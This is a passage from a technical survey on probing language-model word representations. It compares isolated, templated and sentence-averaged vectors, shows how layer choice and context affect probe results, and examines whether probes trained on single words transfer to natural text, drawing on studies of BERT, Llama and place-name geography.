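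In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) found a similar preference for nearby words in BERT. They used probes to identify which of 34 classes a word belonged to in a given passage, for instance whether "Apple" was an organization or a food. They varied the number of words given to BERT on each side of the target, starting from none. The first few words on each side brought most of the improvement, and larger windows added little. In a sentence about people who speak Zande, the probe failed to identify "Zande" as a language when BERT was given the word alone, but succeeded with two words on each side, which included "speak".

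### The word's identity fades and partly returns

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether a word's identity fades steadily from its vector as context builds up. They used recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from a token's vector back to the embedding table and checked whether the nearest row was the right token. The maps worked very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before getting worse again near the end.

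This seems to conflict with the Qwen3-8B results that Osman, Baroni and Macocco report in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026). They recorded the vectors of nouns preceded by at least three full sentences and looked at each vector's nearest neighbors. In early and middle layers, nearly all the neighbors were other uses of the same noun. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets of nouns, still far above the chance level of 1 in 5,000 for a set of 5,000 different nouns.

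The studies used different models and also asked different questions. Uses of "bank" can form a tight cluster in the middle layers even if no single linear map takes every word's cluster back to its embedding row. If so, the middle layers still encode the word's identity, but it is harder to recover with one linear probe for the whole vocabulary. Osman and colleagues also looked only at nouns, while Rizwan and colleagues' probes covered all tokens, including punctuation and common words, whose vectors context changes most.

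The lasting influence of individual words can mislead anyone who uses these vectors to compare meanings. Rizwan and colleagues built sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. The distractor's vector was often closer to the original's than the paraphrase's was. This happened most around the middle of the network, where the tokens were hardest to recover, and became less common in later layers but didn't disappear. A low score on the identity probe therefore doesn't mean that the vectors reflect meaning rather than wording.

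### Words to the right

A decoder's vector for a word cannot draw on the words that follow it. Feng, Ma and colleagues showed the effect of this in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), using five-word sentences to compare BERT with two models based on Llama. They tried to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject is animate, from the vector of each word in the sentence. This worked from any position with BERT, but with the Llama models it worked poorly from positions before that word.

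In a model that reads left to right, a word's vector can't reflect the words that come after it. Repeating the sentence gives every word in the second copy the full sentence to its left, whereas repeating a lone word adds no information. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, repeated sentences this way with Llama 2 on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They answered yes when the cosine between the word's two vectors was above a threshold. Guessing scores 50% on this test, and people score about 80%.

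| Vectors used | Best accuracy | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, sentence once | 63.6% | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2, sentence repeated | 68.1% | 8 of 32 |
| BERT-large | 71.0% | 22 of 24 |

Without standardization, the two Llama 2 scores drop to 60.9% and 64.5%, so the outlier dimensions lower accuracy almost as much as the missing right-hand context does. In Llama 2, accuracy falls again in the higher layers, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model's shift towards predicting the next word.

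Feng and colleagues also tested versions of Llama with extra training that lets attention run in both directions. This training helped the vectors capture later words but weakened their use of earlier ones, and further training on sentence similarity largely restored the balance. The unmodified Llama models did about as well as BERT at predicting human ratings of how concrete a word is in its sentence, or how strongly it relates to sight, hearing and other senses, so missing the later words matters much more for some properties than for others.

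### Context that arrives too late

Even when the helpful words come first, the model may not use them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an attention head at layer 10 can read only the layer-10 vectors of other tokens. If "bank" acquires its river sense at layer 25, a head at layer 10 cannot pass that sense to later tokens.

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, argue that this causes some of models' mistakes about context. In one example, Google's Gemini correctly took "bank" to mean a riverbank when a user described someone going fishing, but in its next reply it said the person could use an ATM there. In their explanation, "bank" takes in information from the fishing clue over the same layers in which the question's tokens take in information from "bank". If the second process finishes first, the model bases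 its answer on a representation of "bank" that hasn't fully taken in the clue.

The tests mainly used Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt contained a clue (the speaker is holding a fishing rod), an ambiguous word (the speaker sees a bank) and a yes-or-no question about the word's meaning. The model scored only if it answered two opposite questions correctly, so guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy was almost perfect without extra text, but dropped sharply when the prompts included up to five unrelated sentences.

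Several experiments suggest that the model must use context to interpret an ambiguous word by about halfway through the network. The model's final answer became readable from the last token at around layer 20, and blocking attention to the clue hurt accuracy only in the first half of the layers. Lepori and colleagues also inserted the ambiguous word's vector into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. With unrelated sentences present, the correct sense appeared at later layers, leaving the model fewer layers in which to use it.

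The strongest evidence comes from moving vectors between layers. Lepori and colleagues copied the vector for the ambiguous word from the second half of the network into an earlier layer of the same run, and the model answered more questions correctly. This also worked when they held the copied vector fixed over the layers in between, so the gain didn't come from extra processing. The late vector already held the right information, and it helped once it was available early enough for the model to use when processing the question. They searched over many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked, which makes the method look better than it is. But adding random noise, also with many attempts per question, helped far less.

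Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and newer models may make this particular mistake less often, but the constraint applies to any standard transformer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also found that layers in the second half of a model have little influence on the computations of later layers and mostly refine the output probabilities. A model can get around the constraint by writing out its reasoning. If it writes that the bank is beside a river, those words enter the next steps at layer 0, so every layer can use them.

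The choice of layer therefore matters when probing in-context vectors. A probe on a late layer may correctly detect the river sense of "bank" even when the model goes on to answer the same prompt as if the word meant a financial institution.

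## Isolated, templated and averaged word vectors compared

The average of a word's in-context vectors is the best single substitute for them, so it is a good standard for judging the isolated vector. Researchers have mostly compared the two indirectly, by testing which better predicts human judgments about words. Several studies add a third vector, taken from a fixed sentence that contains the word but gives almost no information about it.

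Let h(w, c, l) again be the vector for word w in context c after layer l. The three methods are then

isolated vector = h(w, ∅, l)

templated vector = h(w, t(w), l)

averaged vector = (1/n) × [h(w, c₁, l) + h(w, c₂, l) + … + h(w, cₙ, l)]

where ∅ is the empty context, t(w) is the fixed sentence with w inserted, and c₁ to cₙ are natural sentences that contain w.

In a decoder, a word's vector is affected only by the words before it, and the template "What is the meaning of the word bank?" has the same seven words before whichever word is tested. The templated vector, like the isolated vector, therefore depends only on the word and the model. The averaged vector also depends on n sentences that people wrote, which may contain information about the word that the model has not stored.

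### Fifty-eight word properties in ten models

Tikhomirova and Wulff compared all three methods in five encoders and five decoders, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Their probes predicted 58 word properties. Of these, 42 come from people, either as ratings (valence, concreteness, links to touch or smell) or as behavior, such as how quickly people recognize a word. The other 16 are statistics from text collections, mostly about how often a word occurs and how varied its contexts are. They averaged each word's vectors over 50 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text.

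Selectivity is the gap in R² between probes fitted to real values and probes fitted to shuffled ones. Adding context, whether by template or by averaging, raised median selectivity by 0.112 and improved selectivity on all 58 properties. Raw R² rose by 0.106, so almost all of the gain came from better predictions of the real values.

Averaged vectors scored only slightly higher than templated ones, so most of the improvement over isolated vectors seems to come from the template, a phrase that gives the model no information about the particular word. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest the template for large studies because it needs one run per word instead of 50 and scores nearly as well.

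The choice of method also changed which layers seemed to hold meaning. With isolated vectors, selectivity peaked more sharply and later in the network. With either kind of context, it stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak through much of the network. Someone who used only isolated words might conclude that a model handles concreteness in a narrow band of layers, when a probe can read it nearly as well in many others. These differences between methods were about as large as the differences between models.

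To summarize where a property is easiest to read, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculate a center of mass:

center of mass = Σ [relative depth of layer l × s(l)] / Σ s(l)

where s(l) is the selectivity at layer l minus that of the worst layer. Suppose a model has four layers, at relative depths 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with s values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The center of mass is 0.325 / 0.6 ≈ 0.54, just past the middle.

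With averaged vectors, word frequency had an early center of mass in most models, while valence and concreteness came later. This order was largely similar across models, with a rank correlation above 0.30 between every pair and above 0.70 between some models of the same type. The agreement was noisier with isolated vectors. No property was easiest to read at the final layer with any method.

### What else changes when a word gets a sentence

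Tikhomirova and Wulff do not say whether a start token came before the isolated words. This matters for the decoders, because a word in first position can get the vector of an attention sink. They tested Qwen3-32B, and the smaller Qwen3-4B has no start token. If Qwen3-32B has none either, its isolated words probably came first, and the template would have helped just by moving them to a later position. This can't explain the whole gain, though, because context also helped in the encoders, which usually put a marker before a lone word.

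The probes may have widened the gap, since a ridge penalty can suppress the large weights needed to read a small word-specific part of a vector. Tikhomirova and Wulff used penalty strengths between 1,000 and 10,000, which could be too strong for isolated vectors. They interpret these vectors' lower scores as a sign that the information is harder to read linearly, not that it is absent.

An isolated word may not be the same token as the word in a sentence. Many tokenizers include the preceding space in the token, so "bank" at the start of an input and "bank" after another word have different rows in the embedding table. The isolated and in-context vectors then differ from layer 0, before any attention is applied.

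*One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) tested how spaces and short prompts affect seven text embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole input. The scores below are rank correlations between the cosine similarities of the models' vectors and human similarity ratings for 999 word pairs.

| Model | Bare word | Space before the word | "Represent the semantic concept:" before the word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
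| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.495 | 0.567 |
| voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.086 | 0.587 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.566 | 0.486 | 0.654 |

For the Qwen model, adding a leading space accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. For voyage-3, bare words were useless, and the prompt made them usable. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the leading space made the results worse. These vectors also cover the prompt, so the results don't carry over directly to the vector at a single word. But an experimenter should at least try isolated words with and without a leading space before attributing a difference to context.

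### Why averaging works

The benefit of averaging follows from the variance shares in the previous section. Suppose the word accounts for 30% of the variance in its vectors and context for 70%. The word's part is the same in every sentence, so averaging leaves it alone. The context part differs from sentence to sentence, and if the sentences are independent, averaging n of them divides its variance by n:

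word's share after averaging = W / (W + C/n)

where W and C are the original shares of the word and the context. With 50 sentences this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/50) = 0.30 / 0.314, or about 95.5%.

| Sentences averaged | Word's share if it starts at 30% | Word's share if it starts at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 68% | 36% |
| 10 | 81% | 53% |
| 50 | 95.5% | 85% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 98% |

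When the word accounts for a large share of its vector before averaging, the first ten sentences give most of the benefit. When that share is small, as it may be in layers where context has changed the vectors more, getting the same result takes many more sentences.

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, found a pattern of this kind. They computed cosines between words in BERT, GPT-2 and several other models of the time, and correlated them with human ratings of how similar or related the words are. Averaged vectors clearly beat isolated ones on all four sets of ratings. Bommasani and colleagues then varied the number of Wikipedia sentences, with these results for the 12-layer version of BERT:

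| Sentences for all 2,005 words | Mean per word | 999 mixed word pairs | 3,500 verb pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.457 (layer 1) | 0.304 (layer 1) |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.501 (layer 3) | 0.349 (layer 3) |
| 500,000 | 249 | 0.512 (layer 3) | 0.385 (layer 4) |
| 1,000,000 | 499 | 0.513 (layer 3) | 0.395 (layer 4) |

The layer in parentheses scored best, and it tends to be a later one as the number of sentences grows. The shift is larger in the 24-layer BERT, where the best layer for the 999 mixed pairs went from 1 to 6 to 15 as the total rose from 100,000 to 500,000 to 1,000,000 sentences. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to word vectors varying more between contexts in later layers. These layers contain useful information about the word, but extracting it requires averaging over many contexts.

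The scores for verbs kept rising well past 50 sentences per word, which is more than the calculation suggests for a word with a 30% share. One reason may be that the sentences were a random sample, so common words got far more than the mean and rare words far fewer. A word with no sentences got its isolated vector. The top row of the table therefore mixes the two methods, and some of the early improvement comes from replacing isolated vectors.

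### Tasks where isolation costs little

The disadvantage of using isolated words depends on the task. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) compared isolated vectors with vectors averaged over 10 and 100 sentences, using versions of BERT in six languages. In the results below, each vector is also averaged over the embedding layer and the first eight layers.

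| Task | Isolated | 10 sentences | 100 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a word's translation (mean of ten language pairs) | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| Finding documents in another language (mean of six pairs) | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.105 |
| Naming the relation between two English words | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.717 |
| Naming the relation between two German words | 0.674 | 0.681 | 0.680 |

The translation score is 1 if the right word ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. For English and Finnish, Vulić and colleagues report 0.486 for isolated vectors and 0.503 for averages over ten sentences, though their appendix gives the second figure as 0.499. The gap was much larger in document retrieval, where isolated vectors scored more than a quarter lower. In every task, averaging over 100 sentences instead of 10 made little difference.

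The real gap may be larger than in these figures, because Vulić and colleagues covered the 100,000 most frequent words in each language and, when a word didn't appear in their sentences, used its isolated vector in the averaged condition too. The relation task also differs from the others because it trains a neural network on the vectors. The network can learn to ignore whatever all isolated vectors have in common, which a plain cosine can't do.

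In all four language pairs that included Russian, isolated vectors did better than averaged ones. For English and Russian, the scores were 0.487 for isolated words and 0.461 with ten sentences. The sentences themselves may be to blame, since the Russian ones came from United Nations documents and the English ones from the European Parliament. An average taken from one kind of text describes how that kind of text uses the word. (English and Turkish also had different sources, however, and averaging helped there.)

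A narrow source breaks the assumption that the sentences are independent. If the context parts of any two sentences have a correlation r, averaging leaves a context variance of

C × [r + (1 − r)/n]

With r = 0.1 and the earlier shares of 30% and 70%, 50 sentences raise the word's share to only 78%, and adding more cannot raise it above 81%. The context that remains is the vocabulary and subject matter that all the sentences have in common.

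Vulić and colleagues also tested a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. It did worse overall and depended more on context, with translation scores of 0.214 for isolated words and 0.258 with ten sentences. They conclude that models trained on one language store more information about its words even without context.

### Compounds, and how far a template gets

In BERT, a lone word is never in first position, so the model is well suited to testing how much an uninformative sentence helps for reasons other than moving the word out of that position. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023), in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*, ran this test with 628 English compounds such as "handgun" and "muskrat". People had rated each compound for dominance, meaning which of its two parts contributes more to its meaning, and for transparency, meaning how easily its meaning can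 be worked out from the parts. "Handgun" scores 8.13 out of 10 for dominance because "gun" matters more than "hand". "Muskrat" scores only 2.80 for transparency, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Buijtelaar and Pezzelle predicted both ratings from cosines. If L and R are the cosines between the compound's vector and those of its left and right parts, then

dominance = 5 × (R − L) + 5

transparency = 6 × (L + R)/2 + 1

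For example, L = 0.5 and R = 0.8 give a dominance of 6.5 and a transparency of 4.9.

They used isolated words, the template "This is a ..." and averages over up to 100 Wikipedia sentences. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings at the best layer of the 24-layer BERT:

| Rating | Isolated | Templated | Averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | 0.247 | 0.491 | 0.586 |
| Transparency | 0.195 | 0.308 | 0.476 |

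For dominance, the template closed 72% of the gap between isolated vectors and those averaged over natural sentences, so most of the problem with isolated words was that they had no sentence around them. For transparency, it closed only 40%. This may be because judging transparency requires knowing what the whole compound means, and "This is a muskrat" gives almost no clues about that, unlike natural sentences.

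The choice of method even reversed the ranking of the two BERT models. With isolated words, the smaller, 12-layer model scored 0.375 and 0.316 on the two ratings, higher than the 24-layer model on both. Averaged vectors raised its scores to 0.563 and 0.415, but these were lower than the 24-layer model's. GloVe, a 2014 system that stores one fixed vector per word, scored 0.541 on dominance, above both BERT models with isolated words and below both with averaged vectors. A researcher who had tested only isolated words would have concluded that the larger model represented compounds less well and that, on dominance, neither BERT model had improved on GloVe.

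The best averaged vectors for compounds came from high layers, around layers 20 and 21 in the larger model, whereas Bommasani and colleagues usually got their best word-similarity scores from low layers. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle suggest that rating a compound requires a specific interpretation of it, and that later layers encode such interpretations better.

### A case where the template wins

Averaged vectors did worse than templated ones when they were compared with the model's own behavior. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight instruction-tuned decoders a noun and 16 other nouns, and asked them to pick the two most related to it. They repeated this 313 times for each of 5,000 nouns, so that every other noun was offered once as a choice. They counted two nouns as similar if the model's choices for them were similar, and correlated these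 similarities with the cosines between the nouns' vectors.

Word vectors averaged over 50 sentences gave a mean correlation of 0.35 across layers and models. The template "What is the meaning of the word ...?" gave 0.43, and the instructions from the choice task, without the 16 candidates, gave 0.46. The method also affected where in the network meaning seemed to be located. The correlation peaked about 30% of the way through the network with the template and about 72% of the way through with averages. The study did not test words in isolation.

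By contrast, Tikhomirova and Wulff found that averaged vectors did slightly better than vectors from the same template, also with 50 sentences from C4. The different tests may partly explain this. Their probes learned which directions to use for each property, so they could ignore directions that mostly reflect the topics of the sentences, whereas a cosine uses every direction. The choice task also shows the model a noun without a natural sentence, much as the template does, so the templated vector is probably closer to the one the model uses when it chooses. This similarity can't be the full explanation, because averaged vectors also agreed less well than templated ones with FastText (0.15 against 0.21), another set of fixed word vectors that is unrelated to the choice task.

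An averaged vector therefore seems better for predicting what people think a word means, and a templated vector for predicting how a model will answer a question about the word. But averaging also preserves the influence of nearby words that the sentences have in common, such as words about kitchens and injuries in sentences containing "knife". If a probe finds danger in the averaged vector for "knife", the model may associate knives with danger, or the sentences may simply have mentioned injuries. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could remove "knife" from the sentences, average the embedding rows of the remaining words, and check whether a probe does just as well on the result.

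### What an average leaves out

An averaged vector describes the word type "bank", not any particular use of it. If 45 of the 50 sentences are about finance and five are about rivers, the average lies nine tenths of the way from the river sense to the financial one, and may not match the meaning of "bank" in any sentence.

A researcher computes the averaged vector from 50 separate runs, and the model itself never computes it. Because the layers are nonlinear, passing the layer 10 average through layer 11 doesn't generally give the layer 11 average. Averages can show that a property is easier to read at one layer than at another, but not how the model changed the vector between those layers.

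Averaged vectors are also less spread out than the vectors they come from. In the example with shares of 30% and 70%, averaging 50 sentences reduces the total variance to 31.4% of its original value. Averaging therefore removes from the probe's training data almost all of the variation that context causes, which is present in full when the probe is applied to natural sentences.

Averaging loses the most information about whatever is specific to one situation. Suppose one of the 50 sentences is a threat to rob the bank, and this adds 10 units to the word's vector along some direction. The average moves by only 0.2 units in that direction, which would be hard to distinguish from noise with a probe. Bommasani and colleagues leave open what information their averages lose and whether the averages can reliably stand in for the original model. Averaging loses little of a word's dictionary meaning,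 but it may remove the information that matters for studying what a model represents in one particular conversation.

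## Applying a probe fitted on isolated words to natural text

Isolated and averaged vectors contain little or none of the variation that context causes, so researchers can't predict from a good score on them how well a probe will do on a real conversation. They can measure this directly with a transfer test, in which they fit a probe on isolated words and then score it on words in natural text without changing its weights.

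There are two kinds of vector to fit on and two to score on, which makes four combinations. Suppose that dangerous and harmless words differ along one direction when each word is alone, and along another direction, at right angles to the first, when the words appear in sentences. The AUROCs might then be:

| Probe fitted on | Scored on isolated words | Scored on words in sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
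| Isolated words | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Words in sentences | 0.50 | 0.92 |

One probe for danger scores 0.92 when fitted and tested on isolated words, and another scores 0.92 when fitted and tested on sentences. Fitting finds whatever direction separates the training examples, and the two probes found unrelated directions. This difference shows up only when each probe is tested on the other kind of text, where it scores 0.50. The matching scores of 0.92 are therefore not evidence that the model represents danger the same way in both settings.

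### A shift and a rotation

Real failures are usually less extreme, and they come in at least two forms. Suppose a linear probe with weights w gives isolated harmless words an average score of 0 and dangerous ones an average of 2, and the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick one word from each group at random, the difference between their scores averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2, so

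AUROC = Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a cutoff of 1, halfway between the two averages, the probe flags 84% of the dangerous words and 16% of the harmless ones.

Now suppose natural text adds the same vector m to every word's vector. Every score changes by w · m. If w · m is 4, harmless words average 4 and dangerous words average 6. The ranking hasn't changed, so AUROC is still 0.92, but 99.9% of the harmless words now score above the cutoff, so the probe flags them as dangerous. A shift like this could easily happen if the researcher fits the probe on words in first position, because their vectors can share a huge component that later tokens lack. Choosing a new cutoff on natural text fixes the problem.

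A new cutoff doesn't help if the direction has changed. Suppose the two groups' averages are still 2 standard deviations apart in natural text, but the line between them has turned by 60 degrees. Along the old direction, the separation is only 2 × cos 60° = 1, and AUROC falls to Φ(1 / √2) ≈ 0.76. A probe fitted on the natural text would still score 0.92.

| Angle between the directions | Separation along the old direction | AUROC |
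| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

(These figures assume that the vectors in each group spread equally in all directions, which real vectors don't.)

### How a model joins a split word

Busigin and Pinter tested the transfer of their detokenization probe, which predicts whether a model will successfully join the pieces of a split word.

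To define success, they took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "table", and split them into pieces, such as "ta" and "ble". They then measured the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the vector at the last piece and the model's vector for the whole word. A high cosine means the model has rebuilt the word. For the fifth of splits with the highest cosines, Llama 2 7B's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

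The model's predictions depend heavily on where a word is split. The model predicts much the same continuations after "ad" + "vanced" as after "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter found where the model joins a word's pieces by copying activations from a successful run into a failed one. In one experiment, the two words ended in the same piece, as with "poor" cut into "po" + "or", which succeeds, and "error" cut into "err" + "or", which fails. They copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and checked how close the final vector came to the model's vector for "poor". Copying it at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap on average, more than at any other layer. Because the last piece is the same in both runs,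 the copied signal must carry information about the first piece.

A second experiment used pairs of words with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", each split after "fo". Of these two, only "folder" succeeds. Attention brings nearly the same signal from "fo" in both runs, and copying its output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the layer 1 feed-forward network closed 53%, so it is this network that does the combining, using the signal attention supplies.

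This effect of early attention is much larger for split words than for other neighboring tokens. When Busigin and Pinter made the same attention swap between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. Words split into more pieces take more layers. Copying the whole vector at the last piece closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words.

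All twelve models tested show this division of work, but they differ in how many layers they need. For two-piece words, models with rotary position encoding, which encodes relative position within the attention step, reach the 80% mark by layer 3. Models that add a learned position vector to each token reach it between layers 5 and 10.

### The probe works early and fails later

The probe itself is simple. Busigin and Pinter ranked the split words by success, kept the top and bottom fifths, and computed

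direction = (mean of successes − mean of failures) / (length of that difference)

using the vectors at the last piece. A word's score is its vector's dot product with this direction. Leaving out the middle three fifths makes the test easier than it would be on a random sample of splits.

In the isolated condition, the input was a start token and the pieces of one word. In the other, the split word stood in a sentence from Wikipedia, and the researchers measured success again for each sentence. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B at layer 2:

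| Probe fitted on | Scored on isolated words | Scored on Wikipedia sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated words | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Wikipedia sentences | not reported | 0.97 |

On natural text, the probe scored 0.91 on words it had not been fitted on, so it can't have succeeded by memorizing particular words. With shuffled labels, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

Busigin and Pinter repeated the test in the other models, using each model's critical layer, the first layer that reaches the 80% mark. The transferred probe's AUROC stayed within 0.04 of its score on isolated words, with a median gap of 0.004.

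That is a good result, but it only compares the probe's score on sentences with its own score on isolated words. A probe fitted on sentences can do much better. In Pythia-1B, the isolated probe scores about 0.76 on isolated words, so it can't score much above 0.80 on sentences, while a probe fitted on sentences scores above 0.95. The isolated probe's score barely drops on sentences because it was already mediocre on isolated words.

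The transferred score can also be high when the two directions are far apart. Under the assumptions of the rotation example, AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 correspond to separations of about 2.66 and 1.90 standard deviations. The ratio of the smaller separation to the larger is the cosine of about 45 degrees, so a rotation of that size would lower the AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.91. This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the real angle in Llama 2.

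Transfer gets worse in the deeper layers of every model. The transferred probe's AUROC falls below 0.7 in Pythia-6.9B, GPT2-XL and OPT-6.7B, but stays above 0.8 in GPT-J-6B and Gemma-2-2B. Probes fitted and scored on the same kind of input still do well in these layers. The invented table at the start of this section shows a stronger version of the same pattern.

Busigin and Pinter attribute the decay to later layers adding information from the preceding text to the last piece's vector. The difference between success and failure then no longer lies along the direction fitted on isolated words. At the critical layer, the model has just joined the pieces and has not yet brought in much of the sentence, so the vector still resembles the one for the same word in isolation.

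The direction must have changed between isolated words and sentences, because a probe fitted on sentences does well where the probe fitted on isolated words does badly. Each probe is the difference between two averages. If context had only added noise along the old direction, the old probe's score could still have dropped, but the difference between the averages would point the same way as before, and the new probe would do as badly as the old one.

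The success at layer 2 is only weak evidence that probes for other properties would transfer from isolated words to natural text. Whether "po" and "or" form a word depends mostly on those two pieces, and the model computes it in early layers. Other properties, such as whether "bank" refers to a river, depend on the sentence, and researchers usually probe for them in the middle layers, where this transfer was already failing. The isolated words also followed a start token, which kept them out of first position and made transfer easier than it would be from bare words.

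Busigin and Pinter could not include words that the tokenizer always splits, such as most names, because these have no whole-word vector to compare with. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the vector at the last token of a name in a sentence and trained a prompt that makes the model write out the full name. Given only the vector, Phi-2 reproduced 64% of the names exactly. With the original sentence as well, it reproduced 93%. The score without the sentence was 9% for random three-token sequences, so the model builds a special representation for names. But for about a third of the names, the last token's vector wasn't enough to recover the whole name, so a probe that reads only that token may miss information that the model can get from earlier tokens.

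### Place names under different prompts

The best-known probes on names predict geographic location. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the vector at the last token of its name. On held-out places, the probe reached an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off.

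Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the prompt. Asking for the place's latitude and longitude, or hinting that it was in the United States or New York, made little or no difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores markedly. Writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat, probably because capitals interfere with detokenization.

This is weaker evidence than often assumed that the map does not depend on context. The question is a template, so the name's vector still depends only on the name, whereas the random tokens were different for each name. In that respect the random tokens are closer to natural text, which also puts different words before each name, although relevant ones. Gurnee and Tegmark also appear to have fitted a new probe for each prompt. If so, even the good scores show only that location is readable under each prompt, not that one direction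 works for all of them.

They also raised the possibility that a model might store only which country a place is in, and that the probe could learn where each country lies from its training data. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for a city such as Tokyo as the share of all predicted locations that fall closer to the real Tokyo than Tokyo's own prediction does, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position.

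Later work makes the country explanation look stronger. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to fixed vectors. Some were averages of the word vectors in a name (GloVe). Others were vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name. These are the results on 5,984 held-out places:

| Vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
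| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia entry | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Llama 2 is clearly more precise. But guessing each place's location as the average for places in its true country gives an R² of about 0.96, so an R² of 0.9 doesn't require any information about where places lie within a country. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every kind of vector did worse than always guessing the average location of the held-out places.

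Fixed vectors can hold this much geography because the distance between two places largely determines how often their names occur together, according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). The paper proves that this relationship produces map-like arrangements in simple word-vector models, and finds similar arrangements in larger language models.

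Even the spelling of a name helps. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted coordinates from counts of short letter sequences in the names, without using a language model, and got an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. Garg suggests treating such a score as a floor and asking how much of the remaining range a probe covers:

share covered = (probe's R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

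For the largest Llama 2 model and the world places, this is (0.91 − 0.61) / 0.39, or about 77%, so spelling doesn't explain the world map. Spelling may well explain the map of New York City, where the floor is 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest.

A transfer test doesn't always remove such shortcuts. Garg shows that moving a truth probe to statements on a different subject makes the clues in the wording useless, but "Leningrad" is spelled the same in a list and in a news report. A place-name probe that transfers from isolated names to articles could still be relying on the spelling, so the researcher should also compute the spelling floor on the articles.

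### Does the model use the map?

An appendix to Gurnee and Tegmark's paper comes closest to testing the map in natural text. They looked for individual neurons whose weights resemble the probe's direction, switched them off one at a time in Llama 2 7B, and ran the model on Wikipedia articles. For one neuron, the largest increases in loss were mostly at words like "Europe". In a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss at "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the model gave the word about a seventh of its earlier probability. For another neuron, the largest increases were mostly in descriptions of climate. A direction found with bare names thus led to parts of the model that matter in running text. However, the evidence covers only the ten most affected passages for each neuron, and "Europe" and "tropical" are coarse categories of the kind the country explanation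 predicts.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo sentences that ended just before the name of a city's country. At layer 12, they changed the city's vector step by step to make a location probe either more or less accurate. The share of countries the model named correctly rose by only 0.18 percentage points when the probe became more accurate, but fell almost to zero when it became less accurate.

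Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the map and was already close to its best. A less interesting explanation is that a vector can be pushed away from the right answer indefinitely, and one pushed far enough may stop working for any purpose. But such damage alone would not explain another of their experiments, in which moving the vector for Tokyo towards the location of Buenos Aires favored South American countries. On a separate country classifier, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the answer.

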